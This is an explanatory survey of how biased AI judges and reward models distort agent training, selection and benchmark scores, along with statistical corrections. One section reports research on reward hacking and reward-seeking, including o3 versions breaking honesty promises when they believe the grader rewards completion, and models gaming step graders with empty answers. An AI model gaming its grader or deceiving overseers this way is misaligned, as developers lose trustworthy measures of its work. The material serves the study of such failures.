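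Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar divide for agents that gather their own data. Under a coverage condition, the number of episodes needed grows only with H³. But they constructed two-step problems in which learning from outcome rewards takes a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while learning from step rewards takes about the square of that number. They also warn against fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it, because a wrong model can keep the agent away from the episodes that would correct it.

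### Labels that are wrong on average

None of these theorems shows that a biased judge is harmless. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume that the totals are exact. Chen and colleagues, and Ren and Xie, allow noise but require each episode's average label to equal its true return. Their guarantees depend on more data averaging out the noise.

Suppose instead that the average label for an episode τ is R(τ) + β(τ), where R is the true return and β is the judge's bias. With more data, the learner gets better at maximising this sum, but its true return can still fall short of the best achievable by up to twice the largest bias, no matter how many episodes it sees. The bound by Chen and colleagues already has a similar term, proportional to H², for the mismatch between the truth and the functions the learner can represent. That mismatch is a different problem from biased labels, but more data does not remove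 it either.

Some biases still do no harm. Take an outcome judge with the same sensitivity a and the same false-pass rate f for every kind of episode. By the pass-rate formula given earlier, a policy with a true success rate of J receives an average label of

f + (a − f) · J

This rises with J whenever a is greater than f, so better policies still score higher, but telling them apart takes more data. If a − f is 0.25, the differences between policies shrink to a quarter of their true size, and detecting them takes roughly 16 times as many episodes.

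The same constant error rates can mislead when the judge grades steps. If each passed step gets a reward of 1, an episode with T steps, G of them sound, has an average total reward of f · T + (a − f) · G. The term f · T rewards the agent for every step regardless of quality, as the padding bonus does.

Outcome judges mislead when their error rates differ between kinds of episode. In the AgentRewardBench data, GPT-4o as the judge passed 88.4% of successes among the shortest third of episodes and 36.4% among the longest third. Suppose these rates applied, respectively, to a quick method that works half the time and a thorough one that works 90% of the time. Even if the judge never passed a failure, the quick method would earn an average reward of 0.44 and the thorough one 0.33. An agent choosing between them would learn to prefer the quick method, and collecting more episodes would only strengthen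 that preference.

### How bias moves between steps

An error in one of the judge's verdicts can move to other steps, for example through *return redistribution*, which converts a single outcome reward into step rewards. RUDDER, the best-known method, trains a network to predict the final return from the record so far, then gives each step the change in that prediction. If the predicted return rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the agent reads the refund policy, that step earns 0.4.

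Suppose the outcome judge tends to pass failed episodes that end with a confident message. The network learns to predict the judge's verdict, so its prediction jumps when the confident message appears, and the message gets the credit. If one tool call usually comes before such messages, the prediction rises there instead, and the agent learns to favour that tool. When the step rewards add up to the original label, the total error is no larger than the outcome judge's, but the error now looks like specific information about one step. Redistribution also can't recover anything the judge missed, so if skipping the eligibility check doesn't affect the verdict, the agent isn't penalised for skipping it.

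Bias also moves through *bootstrapping*, where a learner updates one estimate from another without waiting for the episode to end. Grześ gives the standard example, an algorithm called Q-learning. After each step, it replaces the old estimate with

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

where α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. If the best estimate at s′ is too high by e, the target for the current step is too high by γe. Further updates carry the error back through the episode, and k steps earlier it has a size of γ^k · e. With γ = 0.99, about 61% of an error in the fiftieth step's estimate would reach the start of the episode. A false pass at the end can therefore change which action the agent prefers at the beginning.

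A constant bonus at each step adds up over the rest of the trajectory. With 50 steps left, a bias of 0.02 per step raises the estimated value by 1.0 without discounting and by 0.79 with γ = 0.99. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates also biases the result upward, just as taking the minimum of noisy step scores biases it downward.

Judges can also steer an agent without training it, by scoring possible next actions as it works. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove that small errors can build up here too. In their example, a model writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and every string without a *c* is equally good. The judge correctly rules out *c* but overrates any string that ends in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the model picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of the correct 50%. Over 400 letters, that makes about 210 *a*'s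 instead of 200, a shift as large as the normal variation between strings. Every string is still valid, but the mix is visibly wrong. For strings of length H, the distortion grows in proportion to ε√H until it levels off, much as bias overtakes noise in a sum of step scores.

Estimates that are one step late can be worse. If the judge's score for an action depends only on what came before it, every possible action gets the same score, and the judge provides no guidance on which to choose.

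Errors do not build up if the judge's scores are consistent with one another, meaning that they are the exact values for some slightly wrong goal. The judge's step errors then amount to a single outcome error. Nothing makes separately learned step scores consistent, so Rohatgi and colleagues also propose an algorithm that sometimes deletes the last step and tries again, with probabilities that depend on the judge's scores. A late score is then useful because it can reveal that the previous step was a mistake. If the algorithm can check final results exactly and the judge's errors are bounded, its output approaches the correct mix at any length. In tests on the letter task with a trained judge, its advantage over choosing step by step grew with the length of the string. The guarantee requires a number of moves that grows at least as fast as the square of the length. It also assumes that every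 step can be undone, as when deleting a letter, so it does not cover actions such as issuing a refund.

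## What happens when agents are trained or selected by a biased judge

A judge's average error is a poor measure of its reliability once a developer or a training algorithm selects for high scores. Suppose a judge accurately scores a support agent's ordinary replies at about 0.8. One reply in a hundred contains a confident false promise and should score 0.3, but the judge gives it 0.9. The average error over all replies is only 0.006. Yet a developer who samples several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a false promise whenever the sample contains one. That happens about 10% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500.

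Training has a similar effect. A common set-up rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Agrawal and colleagues note that the best policy under that trade-off multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. The false promise scores 0.1 more than its rivals, so its share of replies grows from 1% to 7% at β = 0.05, to 60% at β = 0.02, and to more than 99% at β = 0.01.

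### Picking the best of many attempts

The simplest form of selection is best-of-N. A model produces N independent responses to one prompt, a judge passes or fails each, and the developer keeps one that passed. Let p be the share of responses that are correct and α the share of incorrect responses that the judge passes. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the judge never rejects a correct response, the accuracy of the kept response cannot exceed

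p / (p + (1 − p)α)

however many responses the model produces. The kept response is in effect a random draw from those that passed, and these contain correct and incorrect responses in the ratio p to (1 − p)α. Extra samples make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the mix.

If 30% of responses are correct and the judge passes half of the incorrect ones, the ceiling on accuracy is 46%. Five samples come within a fraction of a point of that ceiling, so drawing more barely helps. If the judge passes only 10% of the incorrect responses, the ceiling rises to 81%. Harder tasks have lower ceilings. With the same 10% pass rate for incorrect responses, the ceiling is 34% when only 5% of responses are correct.

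False fails do much less harm if the judge makes no false passes. A judge that rejects half of the correct responses and all of the incorrect ones needs about 20 samples to reach 97% accuracy, compared with 10 for a perfect judge. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on reducing false passes.

That conclusion is too simple for a judge that makes both kinds of error, as nearly all do. The general formula in their proof gives a ceiling of

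p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)α)

where a is the judge's sensitivity. Take the judge with the 81% ceiling and let it also reject half of the correct responses. Its ceiling falls to 68%, because fewer of the responses that pass are now correct. The ceiling depends on the ratio α/a, so making a judge stricter helps only if it cuts false passes by a larger proportion than it cuts correct passes.

In this formula, α describes whole responses, so a step grader's error rate can't be substituted for it directly. The Qwen PRM, for instance, passes 69% of faulty steps, but how often it passes incorrect responses depends on the aggregation rule and on how many steps are faulty. Suppose a response passes only if all its steps pass, and the step verdicts are independent. An incorrect response with one faulty step then passes 0.73 times as often as a correct one of the same length, which gives a ceiling of 37%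 when p = 0.3. With five faulty steps and the same step error rates, the ratio is 0.20 and the ceiling is 68%.

The theorem also assumes that the judge gives only a pass or a fail. With graded scores, the developer keeps the top-scoring candidate instead of a random passing one, and sampling more candidates can then make the result worse, as it does with the false promise.

### Paying for every approved step

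Agrawal and colleagues also used their retrained grader, PRISM, as a source of rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model reached 31.2% with rewards from the original Qwen grader and 42.5% with rewards from PRISM, which passes fewer faulty steps. Accuracy changed little on harder tests. It rose from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500 and from 3.6% to 9.6% on AMC, a set of competition problems, and fell slightly on two others. The AMC percentages are consistent with a rise from 3 to 8 correct answers out of 83.

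A better grader may not help much if the training algorithm combines its scores badly. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared two ways of turning step scores into credit. The standard one gives step t its own reward plus all the later ones:

credit_t = r_t + γ·r_t+1 + γ²·r_t+2 + … + γ^(n−t)·r_n

where n is the number of steps and γ the discount factor. Their alternative uses the lowest score. If w is the worst step,

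credit_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame, because they had no part in producing it.

The softened version used in practice multiplies each score r_i by the weight exp(−r_i/c) / Σ exp(−r_j/c) and adds up the results as usual. A smaller c puts more of the weight on the worst step.

One example from their training data shows the difference. A model had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote three "thinking" steps about how to approach the problem, then six solution steps, several of them wrong. Their PRM gave the wrong steps negative scores. The table leaves out discounting and uses c = 1.

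| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
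| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. When step rewards are summed, the model therefore learns to think more and solve less. The whole response scores 2.54, but its three thinking steps alone score 2.71, so the model would have scored higher by stopping before the solution, and higher still by continuing to discuss the approach. This can happen even if the PRM judges every step correctly because, as in the padded refund run, each approved step adds to the total.

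Under the softened minimum, every step of the failed response becomes less likely, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty.

Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B both ways. With summed scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates, and by update 80 the model averaged around 30% on five mathematical benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, using step scores alone, the model reached 49.3%. Training only on whether the final answer was right gave 48.3% and took about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

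### Rewarding the worst step has its own bias

Taking the minimum over steps removes the reward for adding extra ones, but it leaves a reason to stop early, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the example, the three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, while the full attempt has a minimum of −0.70. Noise strengthens this effect because it lowers the minimum more in longer responses.

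Something like this happened in the longer runs. At update 270, the PRM's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring steps from left to right, with no information about whether anything follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if it is the entire answer. They saw the problem in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. A support agent trained this way might learn to send one courteous sentence and close the request.

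The researchers kept training stable by giving the training algorithm the correct answers to about 800 of their 8,000 problems and using the process reward model (PRM) to score work on the other 7,200. The best model trained this way averaged 53.3% over the five benchmarks, 4 points more than with the PRM's scores alone.

Almost all of the increase in that average comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, or nine more correct answers. The average of the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other starting models gained 2 and 3 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence that checked answers keep training stable is stronger, although the run that combined them with summed scores also collapsed at about update 25.

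A training algorithm can add a length bias even when the judge has none. To tell whether a response is better than usual, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from its reward. Cheng and colleagues describe one version that takes the average reward per step in the other responses and subtracts it from every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.5. A five-step response scores 0, while a ten-step response scores −0.5 because the baseline is subtracted ten times. The model learned to put everything into one very long step, which left the process reward model (PRM) with no other steps to compare. The researchers switched to a baseline calculated over tokens and divided by a fixed maximum length, so that the number of steps no longer matters.

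Checking final answers also misses some failures. In another run, with the PRM's rewards doubled, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers gave such responses no reward, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

### Length bias that appears only during training

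Developers can look for these weaknesses before training, but the model being trained will produce responses unlike the examples they tested. The AI company MiniMax had this problem while training its reasoning model M1. The company used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and a language model as the judge for open-ended tasks. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and returned a score of −1, 0 or 1.

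The judge preferred longer responses even when their reasoning was no better. MiniMax tried to remove this preference in advance by training the judge on responses of many lengths, sources and quality levels, adding examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changing its architecture. These measures often looked adequate in offline tests but then failed to stop the length bias once training was under way.

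The company continuously checked whether responses were growing longer and earning more reward while task success and depth of reasoning stayed the same. If so, it immediately recalibrated the judge and continued training. It also clipped and rescaled rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

MiniMax published no figures for how often it had to recalibrate or how much length it avoided, so this is a practitioner's account rather than a measured effect. But it fits the pattern in the mathematical runs. Training moves a model towards new responses that aren't in an offline test set, which contains only what earlier models wrote. The monitoring also depends on a measure of success independent of the judge. Without one, a developer can't tell whether longer reasoning helps or only raises the judge's scores.

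### Step scores that only redistribute credit

One way to limit the damage from bad step scores is to let the outcome decide whether an episode earns credit or blame, and use step scores only to divide it up. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, propose a method of this kind called TASPO. It starts from GRPO's advantage for episode i,

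A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

where R_i is the reward for the result. GRPO gives every step in the episode this same advantage, so a pointless lookup in a successful refund earns as much as the eligibility check. TASPO multiplies it by a weight for each step t:

A_it = A_i · w_it

The weights all lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε below 1, and they average 1 over the episode. A successful four-step episode with A = 1 might have weights of 1.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.7, so every step still gets positive credit.

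TASPO gets its weights from the agent's own model instead of a judge. A separate language model first reads successful attempts at the same task and writes guidance for the episode at hand, such as which action has to come before another. The agent's model then calculates how much more likely each of its actions would have been with that guidance in view. Actions that the guidance supports get more of the credit if the episode succeeded and less of the blame if it failed.

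Yang and colleagues tested TASPO with three small models on household tasks, online shopping and search questions. Across the nine combinations of model and task, TASPO beat plain GRPO by an average of 10.6 points. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 27.4 points. The largest was for Qwen3-1.7B on the household tasks, where it scored 39.1% with GRPO and 66.5% with TASPO.

Another comparison on the household tasks suggests that the limits on the step signal matter. GRPO alone reached 75.0%. Training the model only to imitate its own guided predictions, with no outcome reward, reached 28.1%. Adding that imitation goal to GRPO reached 81.7%, and TASPO reached 87.9%.

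The same arithmetic would limit the effect of a biased step judge. TASPO measures each score against the episode's average, so leniency applied equally to every step would cancel out. A preference for wordy steps would shift credit towards them, but by at most ε times the size of the advantage. An agent would earn no extra reward by adding steps that the judge approves of.

However, TASPO's step weights don't correct errors in the outcome reward. If an outcome judge approves a refund that skipped the eligibility check, the episode's advantage is positive and so is every weight. Training then reinforces the unchecked refund, though somewhat less than the steps around it. The reward in these experiments came from the environment, so they don't show how TASPO behaves with a biased outcome judge. Yang and colleagues also point out that their guarantees cover the credit for each step but not the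 direction of the resulting change in the model.

### False passes and false fails as rewards

Wang and colleagues, whose phone-agent data appeared earlier, directly tested how much the accuracy of an outcome judge affects the agent it trains. They trained a small agent, UI-TARS-7B, with GRPO on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld. The four runs differed only in the source of the reward. One used the benchmark's built-in state checker, and the other three used the same simple judge, each with a different underlying model. They then used the state checker to measure the results of all four runs.

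The error counts below are calculated from the published rates for 205 labelled episodes, of which 78 were successes. The last two columns give the trained agent's best success rate.

| Source of reward | Successes rejected | Failures passed | Easy tasks | All 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State checker | 10 of 78 | 1 of 127 | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 of 78 | 11 of 127 | 45.4% | 30.2% |
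| GPT-5.2 | 19 of 78 | 4 of 127 | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5 of 78 | 18 of 127 | 39.9% | 26.4% |

As judges, GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 errors, but GPT-5.2 mostly rejected successes, while Qwen mostly passed failures. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did slightly better than the one trained on Qwen's. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that false passes do more harm as rewards than false rejections, because they directly reinforce the wrong behaviour.

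The evidence for that is weak. On the full set of tasks the difference is only about two tasks, and it disappears if one compares the agents at the end of training instead of at their best. The GPT-5-mini run is also evidence against it, because GPT-5-mini passed nearly three times as many failures as GPT-5.2 and still trained a better agent. GPT-5-mini rejected far fewer successes, which matters when an agent seldom succeeds and has few good examples to learn from. Best-of-N can make up for false fails by drawing more samples, but a training run can draw only a limited number.

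The state checker's large lead should also be discounted somewhat, because the agent trained on it was learning to satisfy the same program that later graded it, including that program's quirks.

### Learning to please the grader

In all these cases, training could have reinforced whatever scored well without the model knowing that a judge existed. A capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, which is taking actions that earn a high reward but that the designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, though it has no concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but refrains because a grader would probably notice,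 is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the grader's preferences from the developer's by changing what a model believes about them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then measured how differently the copies behaved. They avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

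The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-only training run, with no safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the models broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards task completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
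|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had become much more responsive to what it believed the grader would reward. It was not simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed honesty would score well.

In tests of coding style, the documents said, for instance, that the grader prefers one kind of quotation mark and users prefer another. Averaged over 14 such tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. The researchers then compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour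 by 33 points in the original and 86 points in the version trained to cheat.

An agent that learns only by trial and error has to stumble on the false promise before training can reinforce it, which is the main protection when a judge's weakness is rare. A reward-seeking agent could get around this protection by guessing that the judge likes confident endings and writing one every time. If it believed that the judge reads only the final reply, it would have no reason to check eligibility before a refund. The judge's errors would then recur in the same direction across steps and episodes, because the agent would be aiming for them.

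Training might favour reward-seeking over ordinary tricks because a trick usually works in one environment, whereas guessing what the grader wants works in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post that explores this with a toy mathematical model, finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety lets it take over even in an AI that hardly ever reasons about reward at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI organisations, develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that arguments like this can be tested. The paper also reports tests of the framework on real training runs.

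Reward-seeking doesn't seem to follow from every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Its training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, but a single comparison between two very different models can't settle that.

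## Measuring and correcting judge error on trajectories

A developer who can't remove a judge's errors can measure them on human-labelled episodes and then correct the judge's totals. This doesn't fix individual verdicts, so it can't help an agent that has already trained on them. But benchmarking requires only each agent's success rate, which a correction can in principle recover. The usual correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every agent's episodes, which is doubtful when some agents produce much longer trajectories than others.

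### The standard correction

Let θ be an agent's true success rate, s the judge's sensitivity and t its specificity. By the pass-rate formula given earlier, the judge passes a share of the agent's episodes equal to

p = θ·s + (1 − θ)·(1 − t)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds a full procedure around it. People and the judge both grade a calibration set. The developer compares their verdicts to estimate s and t, then uses these estimates to correct the judge's pass rate on a much larger test set without human labels.

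Suppose s is 0.9 and t is 0.7. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its episodes, this judge passes 48% of them, and the formula corrects 0.48 to 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. Without the correction, the judge overrates every agent whose true success rate is below 75% and underrates every agent above it, because false passes become rarer and false fails more common as the success rate rises.

The denominator, s + t − 1, is called Youden's index, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad episodes equally often. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in p, s and t. For the judge above and an agent with a 50% success rate, estimating s and t from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures gives a 95% interval of about 9 percentage points either way, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Having people grade 200 of the agent's own episodes, without using the judge,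 would give an interval of about 7 points either way.

The correction therefore doesn't always save labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, it saves labels only when both exceed about 85% and the agent's success rate is not too close to 0 or 100%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

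### When agents produce different episodes

The formula still works if the calibration set and the test set contain different shares of successes. But the judge must have the same chance of passing a success in both sets, and the same chance of failing a failure. A developer who measures s and t once and reuses them for every agent assumes that they are the same for all agents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review items to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

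Ameur and colleagues explain why the assumption can fail even if the judge never learns which agent it is grading. The judge's accuracy may depend on features of the trajectory, such as its length, the type of task or the number of tool calls. If agents differ in those features, the judge's average error rates differ between agents too.

Take an agent that succeeds half the time. The developer has calibrated the judge on mostly short episodes and found s = 0.8 and t = 0.9. This agent's episodes are longer, and on them the judge's sensitivity is only 0.5, while its specificity is still 0.9. The judge passes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% of the episodes. The corrected score is then

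(0.3 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286

The true rate is 0.5, so the correction leaves the developer slightly further from it than the raw pass rate of 0.3.

Ameur and colleagues prove a general formula for this error. If s₀ and t₀ are the calibration rates and s* and t* are the judge's actual rates on the agent's episodes, the corrected score settles at θ + B, where

B = [θ·(s* − s₀) + (1 − θ)·(t₀ − t*)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

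In the example, B is 0.5 × (−0.3)/0.7 = −0.214. Uneven judge accuracy does harm only if the agents' mixes of episodes differ in ways that affect that accuracy.

The effect of a drop in sensitivity on the corrected score also depends on its cause. A judge that misreads long episodes passes fewer successes but more failures, so the two errors partly offset each other. If specificity in the example also fell by 0.3, to 0.6, the errors would cancel and the corrected score would be 0.5. A judge that treats length as a sign of failure becomes stricter on long episodes, so the changes in sensitivity and specificity both lower the score. If its specificity on those episodes were 1.0, the corrected score would be 0.214.

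If the bias is the same for every agent, the ranking doesn't change. If agent a is truly better than agent b, the corrected scores reverse their order exactly when the difference in bias, B_b − B_a, is larger than the difference in true success rate, θ_a − θ_b. Suppose a rival succeeds 40% of the time on short episodes like those in the calibration set. Its corrected score is accurate at 0.40, so it ranks above the agent in the example, which scores 0.286 even though it succeeds 50% of the time.

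### Corrections that made comparisons worse

The best test of this argument is *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which calibrated each judge on one agent's labelled trajectories and applied the correction to another agent. The average error in the estimated gap between two agents rose from 4.3 to 6.7 percentage points, and the correction did worse than the raw verdicts in 58.3% of 180 comparisons. The paper attributes this both to error rates that differ between agents and to the noise that any correction adds. The differences in error rates were usually modest, though. Only 10 of 90 comparisons showed a statistically significant error from the judge treating two agents' trajectories differently.

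Ameur and colleagues report results from a similar test on AgentRewardBench, taken from an earlier analysis. The test calibrated judges on all agents but one, then corrected the score of the agent left out. The corrected scores ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low.

Calibration can also fail badly on single answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows Gemma's lead as estimated by each method, with Mistral Large as the judge.

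| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Labelled sample of each model's answers, adjusted by the judge | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model higher, with high apparent confidence. The judge's Youden's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished correct from incorrect answers by Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the last method identified the better model, and it overstated that model's lead.

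Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model, and the difference between models, before trusting a correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and their indices did not differ by a statistically significant amount, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

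### Auditing a random sample

Ameur and colleagues tested the standard correction on a simulated leaderboard of four agents, so they knew the true success rates. For the correction, they used the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration episodes. Any remaining bias therefore came from applying those rates to other agents. The largest bias for any agent was 0.245, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. In 250 repetitions, the correction never ranked all four agents correctly.

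Their remedy is to have people grade a random sample of each agent's own episodes. A statistical model first predicts the chance of success for every episode from the judge's verdict and features such as length. People then label some episodes, each chosen with a known probability φ. The estimated success rate is the average over all episodes of

m + (R/φ)·(Y − m)

where m is the prediction, Y is the human label (1 for success, 0 for failure), and R is 1 if a person checked the episode and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting.

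Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of success for each of 1,000 episodes. People check 100 of them at random, so φ = 0.1, and find that 50 succeeded. The success rate in the checked sample is therefore 0.1 below the prediction. Each checked episode is weighted by ten to represent the full set, so the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Systematic prediction errors also appear in the random sample, so the audit corrects for them on average, whatever their cause.

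The judge still makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 episodes, 120 random audits and a 50% success rate, the audit labels alone give a standard error of 4.6 points. Adding a judge that correctly classifies 89% of successes and 89% of failures reduces it to 3.1 points. A useless judge would leave it at 4.6 points without introducing any bias.

In the simulated benchmark, auditing kept the bias below 0.003 for every agent, and about 94% to 95% of the intervals contained the true rate. Checking uncertain episodes more often than clear ones helped only a little. In a separate simulation, checking all episodes with equal probability gave a variance less than 8% above that of the best possible design, so a developer may prefer the simpler method.

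The guarantee depends on how the developer runs the audit:

- Every episode must have a known, non-zero chance of selection. Checking only the episodes that look suspicious breaks the method.
- The prediction for an episode must not use that episode's own human label.
- The episodes must be a fair sample of the tasks the developer cares about.
- The human labels must be right. If the reviewers see only the agent's reply, they will miss the same skipped eligibility checks as an outcome judge.

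Developers must also set a stopping rule in advance, because ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable if they check the results after each episode and stop once one agent seems clearly ahead, as many would. In 200 simulated audits with a check after every episode, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

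### Calibrating by length and task

A developer could measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of episode instead of auditing every agent. Long web tasks would get one pair of rates and short support requests another. The developer would correct the judge's results for each group using that group's rates, then average the corrected results, weighted by how often the agent produces each kind of episode. If the groups capture everything that affects the judge's accuracy, the developer can use the same rates for every agent.

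The number of labels needed grows quickly, however. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups, one for each combination of four length ranges, four task families and three levels of tool use. They used a group's own rates only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, and otherwise used the overall rates.

| Calibration labels | Share of the agent's episodes in groups with enough labels | Average error |
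|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Auditing a random 12% of the agent's episodes gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. The paper doesn't give the number of episodes, so we can't directly compare the total number of human labels each method needs. Calibration labels can also be reused, while each new agent needs its own audit, so a developer who tests hundreds of similar agents might still prefer calibration by group.

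If some groups have no labels, the developer can report a range for the success rate. In one simulated case, the groups with reliable rates contributed 0.445 to the success rate, and the other groups held 20% of the episodes. The true success rate therefore had to be between 0.445, if all of those episodes failed, and 0.645, if they all succeeded. It was 0.525, but applying the rates from short episodes to the other groups gave 0.431, which is below this range.

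### More votes and more judges

A cheaper idea is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This reduces noise that changes from one call to the next, but it also makes the judge's more likely verdict on each episode even more likely, whether or not that verdict is correct. If a judge has an 80% chance of passing a particular successful episode on each independent call, a majority of three passes it 89.6% of the time. If the chance is only 30%, the majority passes it 21.6% of the time.

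Majority voting can widen the accuracy gap between episodes the judge evaluates well and those it evaluates badly. Suppose that in the earlier example each successful long episode has a 50% chance of passing on every call. Taking the majority of three votes leaves that chance at 50%, but it raises sensitivity on the calibration episodes from 0.8 to 0.896 and specificity on all episodes from 0.9 to 0.972. After recalibration, the agent's corrected score is 0.272, slightly worse than the 0.286 from a single vote.

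On the simulated support desk, using three votes did not help Mohammadi's small step judge, and it raised the time per trajectory from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases no vote flagged the run. Failing a run whenever any vote flagged it would have caught 36% of the invented promises instead of 16%, while raising false alarms on clean runs from 1% to 2%. The test used only one 14-billion-parameter model, so a stronger judge might behave differently, but a developer can easily check whether repeated votes ever disagree before adopting them.

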